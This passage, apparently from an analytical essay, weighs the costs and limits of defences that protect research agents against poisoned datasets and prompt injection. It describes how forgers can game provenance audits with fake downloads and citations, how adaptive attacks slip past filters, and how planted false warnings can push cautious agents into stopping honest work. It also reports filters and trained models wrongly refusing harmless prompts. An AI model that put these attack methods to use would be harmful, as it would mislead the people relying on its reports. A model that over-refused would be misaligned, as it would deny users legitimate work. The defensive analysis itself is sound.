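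That comparison works only if the other data are independent, and an agent that chooses its own comparison files may choose several by the same forger. Schlichtkrull suggests databases of earlier fact-checks as another independent source. These can be very effective against claims that someone has already investigated, but they would not help with a dataset uploaded last week. Signatures and trusted databases also fail if an attacker gains control of them.

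### When forgeable signals outvote the others

The audit includes both strong and weak signals, and the agent merges the audit's five scores into one verdict. In the researchers' regression, the comparison with related datasets had by far the highest odds ratio (about 648), which at first seems reassuring because that comparison is hard to fake.

However, odds ratios multiply, so a forger who improved the scores for papers and popularity by one step each would cut the odds of a high-risk verdict by a factor of 33 × 30 = 990. That would more than cancel a comparison score that was one step worse. The estimates are too unstable to take this calculation literally, but in any method that adds up scores, enough easily forged evidence can outweigh a serious contradiction.

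Under a safer rule, popularity and citations could not offset a conflict with independent data. If the "corrected" sleeping-pill file disagreed with the other nine, the agent would have to explain the difference before using it, even if the file had thousands of downloads. Nobody has tested such a rule. A better way of combining the scores might also reduce the audit's false alarms.

### When agents supply the downloads and citations

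Popularity and citations are useful because they reflect the judgement of people who have looked at the data. They will reflect that judgement less as agents do more of the downloading and writing. If 1,000 doctors' agents investigated the sleeping pill without a defence, they would download the poisoned file about 840 times, at the average retrieval rate that Gyevnár and colleagues measured. An audited agent that rejects the file has usually downloaded it too, so even a rejection can make the file look more popular.

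Citations can create a similar loop. If an agent misleads an honest scientist, the resulting paper may cite the false dataset. The next agent to audit the dataset then finds a genuine scientist's paper citing it and gives it a better score. The researchers warn that even one published finding based on a false dataset may make the dataset more credible and the attacker harder to connect with it. Knowledge graphs built from published papers, which others have proposed for checking models' claims, could include the same false findings.

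A simple formula shows how much information is lost. Let g be the chance that a researcher who comes across a genuine dataset cites it, and f the chance for a false one. After n independent citations,

odds that the dataset is genuine = initial odds × (g / f)ⁿ

If careful people cite genuine data ten times as often as false data, three independent citations multiply the odds that the data are genuine by 1,000. If agents can hardly tell the two apart and the ratio is 1.2, three citations multiply the odds by only about 1.7. Even 1.7 is too high when agents follow one another's citations, because those citations are not independent.

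One remedy is to separate the activity of people from that of agents. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that science has no persistent, verifiable way to identify the agent behind an analysis and the person using it, although work on general identifiers for agents has begun. With reliable identifiers, a platform could show that a dataset had 5,000 downloads by agents and three by people, though an attacker could still pay people to download it. Gyevnár and colleagues also suggest that platforms monitor dataset statistics more strictly.

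### Is it enough to raise the attacker's costs?

Supporters of imperfect defences can reply that most security makes attacks difficult rather than impossible. A forger who has to invent a consistent set of fracture records, find a credible paper and avoid contradicting nine other datasets may give up or choose an easier subject. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for filters, which they consider useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that getting past their Sanitizer takes a much more capable attacker.

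The counter-argument is that a forger pays once and can mislead many people. In the past, a company that wanted to manufacture scientific doubt had to fund studies, hire ghostwriters and recruit academics. With a poisoned dataset, other people's agents produce the misleading analyses. Suppose a forgery costs £1,000 and 10,000 users ask a relevant question under the conditions of the audit experiment.

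| | Reports containing the false result | Attacker's cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, forgery costs £1,000 | About 7,730 | £0.13 |
| Audit, forgery costs £1,000 | About 870 | £1.15 |
| Audit, forgery costs £10,000 | About 870 | £11.50 |

The audit would spare nearly 7,000 users, so it is worthwhile even if it never deters the attacker. But a company with millions at stake could easily pay £11.50 per report. The last row is also optimistic, because it assumes that spending the extra £9,000 doesn't make the forgery more likely to pass the audit. If thousands of agents run the same published audit, a file that passes it once will probably pass many times.

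A forgery that reaches many agents also gives defenders more chances to catch it. Suppose each audited agent has only a 1% chance of flagging an adaptive forgery. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 flags it is about 99%. That helps the other 499 users only if the warning reaches them or leads the platform to remove the file.

However, counting warnings would not be enough to identify forged data. In the audit experiment, agents wrongly rejected genuine data in 2% of runs, so an honest dataset could collect as many warnings as a very good forgery. Before removing a file, someone would have to compare it with data that the uploader does not control.

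## What the defences cost

Comparing a suspicious file with independent data takes time and money. A defence can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, lead it to reject honest data, or need regular maintenance. Researchers have measured these drawbacks less often than they have measured attacks, and most available figures are for defences against prompt injection.

### Tokens and waiting time

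Companies usually charge for language models by the token, so extra reading and writing adds to the bill as well as the running time. A 150-word verification prompt, like the one Zhu and colleagues tested, adds almost nothing to the bill by itself. It becomes expensive only if the agent follows it, because the agent then runs more searches and reads more documents.

The cost can also grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose each tool call adds t tokens to the prompt. The program sends the whole prompt back after every call, so over n calls the model reads about

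t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1) / 2

If each call adds 2,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, 20 calls use 420,000 tokens in total and 40 calls use 1.64 million, almost four times as many. Real bills rise less steeply because companies often charge less for repeated text and agents shorten long histories. Running the checks in a separate agent with a short context would also slow the rise.

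Gyevnár and colleagues give no token or time figures with their results for the provenance audit. It must add a good deal of work, since the agent runs five checks on each dataset, or 15 for the doctor's three files, and one of the five requires it to retrieve further datasets. Three agents with only the persona detected nearly as much between them as one audited agent, so the audit is the better choice as long as it takes less work than three runs with the persona.

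In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of several defences against prompt injection. They ran Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks with no attack present. Their own method, also called PIPETTE, trains the model to resist planted commands.

| Defence | How it works | Change in tokens | Time, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
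| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | −18% to +6% | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| PromptGuard | A separate classifier discards text that it flags | −12% to −1% | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's request hidden, and compares its actions | +40% to +58% | 2.0 to 3.5 times |
| DataSentinel | A second model tries to repeat a secret word while reading the text; failure suggests a planted command | −11% to +2% | 2.9 to 10 times |
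| PIPETTE | Training before release | −28% to +16% | 0.9 to 1.1 times |

DataSentinel hardly changed the token count but made runs take up to ten times as long, presumably because the count leaves out the second model's tokens. Time is therefore the more reliable measure. The comparison by He and colleagues excludes CaMeL because its number of model calls varies too much from run to run.

PIPETTE takes little compute to run because the developer does the heavy computation in advance. Its published settings imply about 18,000 practice runs to find attacks and another 14,400 to train the agent.

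Reading documents separately, as RobustRAG does, takes more model calls, but the model reads roughly the same amount of text, plus the question each time. Overlapping groups require more reading because documents appear in more than one group. A system that read all 56 possible groups of three from eight documents would read 168 documents' worth of text instead of eight.

### When a correct warning loses the work

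A filter that detects an attack can also prevent the model from finishing the user's task. He et al. tested PromptGuard against planted commands that imitate the formatting of the model's own conversation. Without a defence, Qwen3-4B followed the planted commands in 46.2% of 420 runs and finished the user's task in 31.9%. With PromptGuard, those rates fell to 0.2% and 16.2%. When the filter flags a command, it discards the whole document, including the information the user needed.

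False alarms don't explain this loss. With no attack present, the agent finished 62 of 97 tasks with PromptGuard and 60 without it. (On another model, Llama-8B, the filter did do harm without an attack, and the count fell from 39 to 31.)

The comparison is somewhat biased against the filter, because an agent can finish the user's task and obey the attacker in the same run. The 31.9% without a defence may include many such runs, but the 16.2% with the filter can include almost none. A better measure would count only tasks that the agent finished without also doing what the attacker wanted.

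Training can cause a similar loss. If developers reward an agent only for the outcome of a whole run, it may learn to give up whenever something looks suspicious. PIPETTE avoids this by also scoring each token the agent writes:

score = log [ P(token, if told to ignore the planted command) / P(token, if told to obey it) ]

A positive score means that the token fits the user's task better than the attacker's task, so the agent can learn which part of its behaviour was wrong instead of learning to avoid the whole document. Under the same attack, the trained agent obeyed the attacker in 1.4% of runs and finished the user's task in 58.1%. It also finished 63 of the 97 clean tasks, a gain of three that could easily be chance.

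The difference was larger on Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger model. It finished 91 clean tasks without a defence, 90 with PIPETTE and 82 with SecOPD, an earlier training method. A defence can therefore avoid losing much legitimate work, at least against this kind of attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises buyers to ask vendors how often a hardened agent still finishes its job. In the doctor's case, PIPETTE would still miss the false data, because it teaches the agent to reject new goals in retrieved text but accept facts that serve the user's goal.

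The harm from discarding a source depends on what else it contained. The doctor loses nothing if the agent drops the tenth sleeping-pill dataset, because the original dataset contains everything worth keeping. But if someone adds a false sentence to a long forum thread, a filter that drops the thread also removes every honest comment in it.

The effect of other structural defences on performance has varied. Agents with CaMeL-style defences completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks in one comparison, while dropping user-generated pages hardly changed the ratings of Co-STORM's reports. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the audit. Gyevnár and colleagues tracked what happened to the poisoned dataset but did not score how complete or useful the reports were.

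An agent may also keep all its sources and refuse to choose between them, in which case the doctor would learn only that the datasets disagree. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* counts this as an effect of the attack only if a conflict with a fake document caused the refusal. A more suspicious agent could well fail this way more often.

### How many warnings would be right?

With the audit's detection rate of 77.3% and false alarm rate of 2.0%, the share of warnings that would be right depends on how common poisoned data are. If q is the share of datasets that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

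share of warnings that are right = q × d / [ q × d + (1 − q) × f ]

For 10,000 datasets, this gives:

| Share of datasets poisoned | Poisoned datasets flagged | Honest datasets flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 | 773 | 180 | 81% |
| One in 100 | 77 | 198 | 28% |
| One in 1,000 | 8 | 200 | 4% |

Half the warnings would be right if about one dataset in 40 were poisoned. Nobody knows the real share. Gyevnár and colleagues say nobody has yet observed the attack outside experiments, so the share may be very small on most subjects, but it could be much higher on those where a company has a lot of money at stake.

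These figures are illustrative because the 2.0% false-alarm rate is per run (three out of 150), not per dataset. If an agent examined an average of five genuine datasets per run, the rate per dataset would be about 0.4%, and 16% of warnings would be right even when only one dataset in 1,000 was poisoned. The small number of false alarms adds more uncertainty. Even if the 2.0% is treated as a rate per dataset, its 95% interval means that between about 1% and 10% of warnings would be right at that same level of poisoning.

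The two rates also measure slightly different things. The 77.3% includes runs in which the agent blamed an honest mistake, while the 2.0% counts only cases in which the agent recommended against using a genuine dataset, and excludes milder doubts about one.

A warning that is usually wrong can still save work. Suppose a data platform audits 10,000 datasets, ten of them poisoned, and its detector flags about 208, including about eight of the forgeries. If a person needs half an hour to check each dataset, checking the flagged ones takes 104 hours, while checking all of them would take 5,000. But deleting every flagged dataset automatically would do damage, because it would remove 25 honest datasets for every forgery.

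### Harmless text that resembles an attack

There is much more evidence about false alarms from defences against planted commands. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied StruQ and SecAlign, two ways of training a model to resist such commands, by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt and recording how often the model refused each.

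Before this training, Llama-3 refused the second question 4% of the time. Afterwards, it refused 90% of the time with StruQ and 34% with SecAlign, although it still answered nearly all the first questions. Mistral showed the same pattern, refusing the second question 62% of the time with StruQ and 90% with SecAlign. This is probably because attacks in the training data usually came late in the prompt, so the models learned to treat late text as an attack.

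Li and colleagues also gave harmless prompts to five filters. Some of the prompts contained words that are common in attacks, such as "override".

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts rejected | Harmless prompts with trigger words rejected | The latter with those words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
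| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper claims that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure compares the first two columns, which come from different collections of prompts. In the last two columns, which are a fairer comparison, the words account for 30 percentage points with ProtectAIv2, 11 with LakeraGuard and only one with Deepset. The words matter for some filters, but something else about these prompts must have caused much of the increase.

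The language models in this study are old, and none was working as a research agent. Still, honest data often come with text that a crude filter could wrongly flag as a command. For example, a hospital that corrected its fracture records might well tell readers to disregard the previous version.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies false warnings meant to make a cautious agent stop legitimate work. A forger targeting a research agent might cast doubt on the nine genuine sleeping-pill datasets instead of trying to make the tenth look sound. Some undefended agents in the audit study already believed such criticism, and telling agents to be suspicious could make this worse unless they also have to check the criticism.

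### Who keeps the defence working?

Upkeep is the least measured burden of these defences. There seem to be no published figures for how many hours any of them takes to maintain, so only the kind of work involved is clear.

A checklist is easy to edit, but someone has to learn about new forgeries, add checks for them, and retest the list whenever the model changes.

Thorough retesting takes so much computing time that a doctor who writes her own verification prompt will never do it. The two adaptive attacks that He and colleagues used need up to about 250 runs each for a single task. Trying both on all 420 combinations of task and attack goal would have taken up to 209,160 runs for each defence, so the researchers chose 40 combinations instead. For a research agent that takes half an hour per run, the full test would need about 12 years of computing time, although many runs could happen at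 once.

Systems such as CaMeL need policies for their tools. When a research group adds a new database or statistics program, someone has to decide what the agent may do with it. If the policy is too loose, the protection has a gap. An overly strict policy makes the agent ask for approval so often that people may start approving requests without reading them.

Signatures need less judgement but more organisation. Suppose a thief steals a hospital's signing key in March and the hospital finds out in June. The hospital has to cancel the key, tell everyone who relies on it, and sign its genuine files again with a new one. Files signed before March can still be trusted only if an independent record proves when the hospital signed them. The hospital pays for all this, but most of the benefit goes to people who use its data, so it may have little reason to start signing.

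Lists of approved publishers go out of date. They leave out new research groups until someone adds them, and they can still include a publisher that has stopped checking its uploads if no one has noticed.

### New findings look suspicious too

In research, the audit can also penalise honest data for being new or surprising. A dataset uploaded last week has few downloads and no papers citing it. If its result is surprising, it also disagrees with related datasets, so it would do badly on three of the audit's five checks.

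If the tenth sleeping-pill file were a real correction, it would look almost exactly like the forgery. The publisher of the original might, for example, have counted some fractures twice among people who took the pill. The publisher could sign a correction, but if an outside researcher found the mistake, the researcher's correction would lack the publisher's signature, and a strict agent would repeat the original error.

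Audited agents may reject honest new datasets more often than familiar ones, but no experiment seems to have tested this. There are some indirect signs. Karunanidhi's memory system, for example, hid genuine evidence when it strongly preferred trusted sources. The audit's false alarms came from real statistical oddities, which a surprising but true dataset may also contain. An agent that rejects data that haven't been peer reviewed would also reject most honest datasets in their first months.

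An average false alarm rate can also hide the problem. Suppose 5% of honest datasets are new or obscure, and the audit rejects 21% of those but only 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be

0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1% = 2%

That would match the rate in the experiment, but it would mean losing one in five of the new datasets. The genuine data that Gyevnár and colleagues copied included Stanford's records of police stops and California's official reports on self-driving cars. These sources are well known, so the 2.0% is weak evidence about obscure ones.

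Scientists also distrust a single surprising result, often with good reason. But they can usually read the study and decide for themselves, whereas a doctor who receives a finished report may never learn that the agent left a dataset out. Separate verdicts for suspect data and data that nobody has confirmed yet would be better. The agent could then report an unconfirmed result, say why it is uncertain, and keep it out of the main conclusion.

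This would let some forgeries into the report with a caveat, which Gyevnár and colleagues count as a partial success for the attacker. A defence designed only to score well on that measure would leave out everything doubtful. To measure how often a defence leaves out sound data, researchers could give agents surprising datasets that later studies confirmed, and hide everything published after each dataset's release. The findings would have to be very recent, or the model might already have learned in training that they were true.

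The table sets the costs of the main defences beside their benefits.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona or verification prompt | Some false conclusions | Most forgeries, which the agent does not flag | Very little text, plus any extra searches; retesting on new models |
| Provenance audit | Most forgeries whose makers did not plan for it | Possibly forgeries designed to pass it, which nobody has tested | Extra searches and downloads, with no published figure; false alarms in 3 of 150 runs; perhaps new or obscure data |
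| Second agent that checks the report | Some false claims before the user reads them | Claims for which it finds the same false support | A search for each important claim |
| Several agents on the same question | Forgeries that one agent overlooks | Forgeries that mislead all of them | A full run for each agent; more false alarms |
| Filter for planted commands | Many standard prompt injections | False data without commands; many adaptive attacks | Whole documents lost; many false alarms with some filters |
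| Training against planted commands | Nearly all standard prompt injections | False data; some adaptive attacks | Thousands of training runs; lost tasks with some methods |
| CaMeL and similar limits on actions | Forbidden actions, however the attacker words the text | False figures in a report | Lost tasks, especially when plans must change; policies and approvals |
| Separate reading and voting | One false source among several honest ones | A false majority; copies that pass as independent sources | More model calls; no answer when the evidence is spread across documents |
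| Signatures and approved sources | Forgeries from unknown publishers | Errors by trusted publishers; stolen keys | Upkeep of keys and lists; honest data from unknown publishers |
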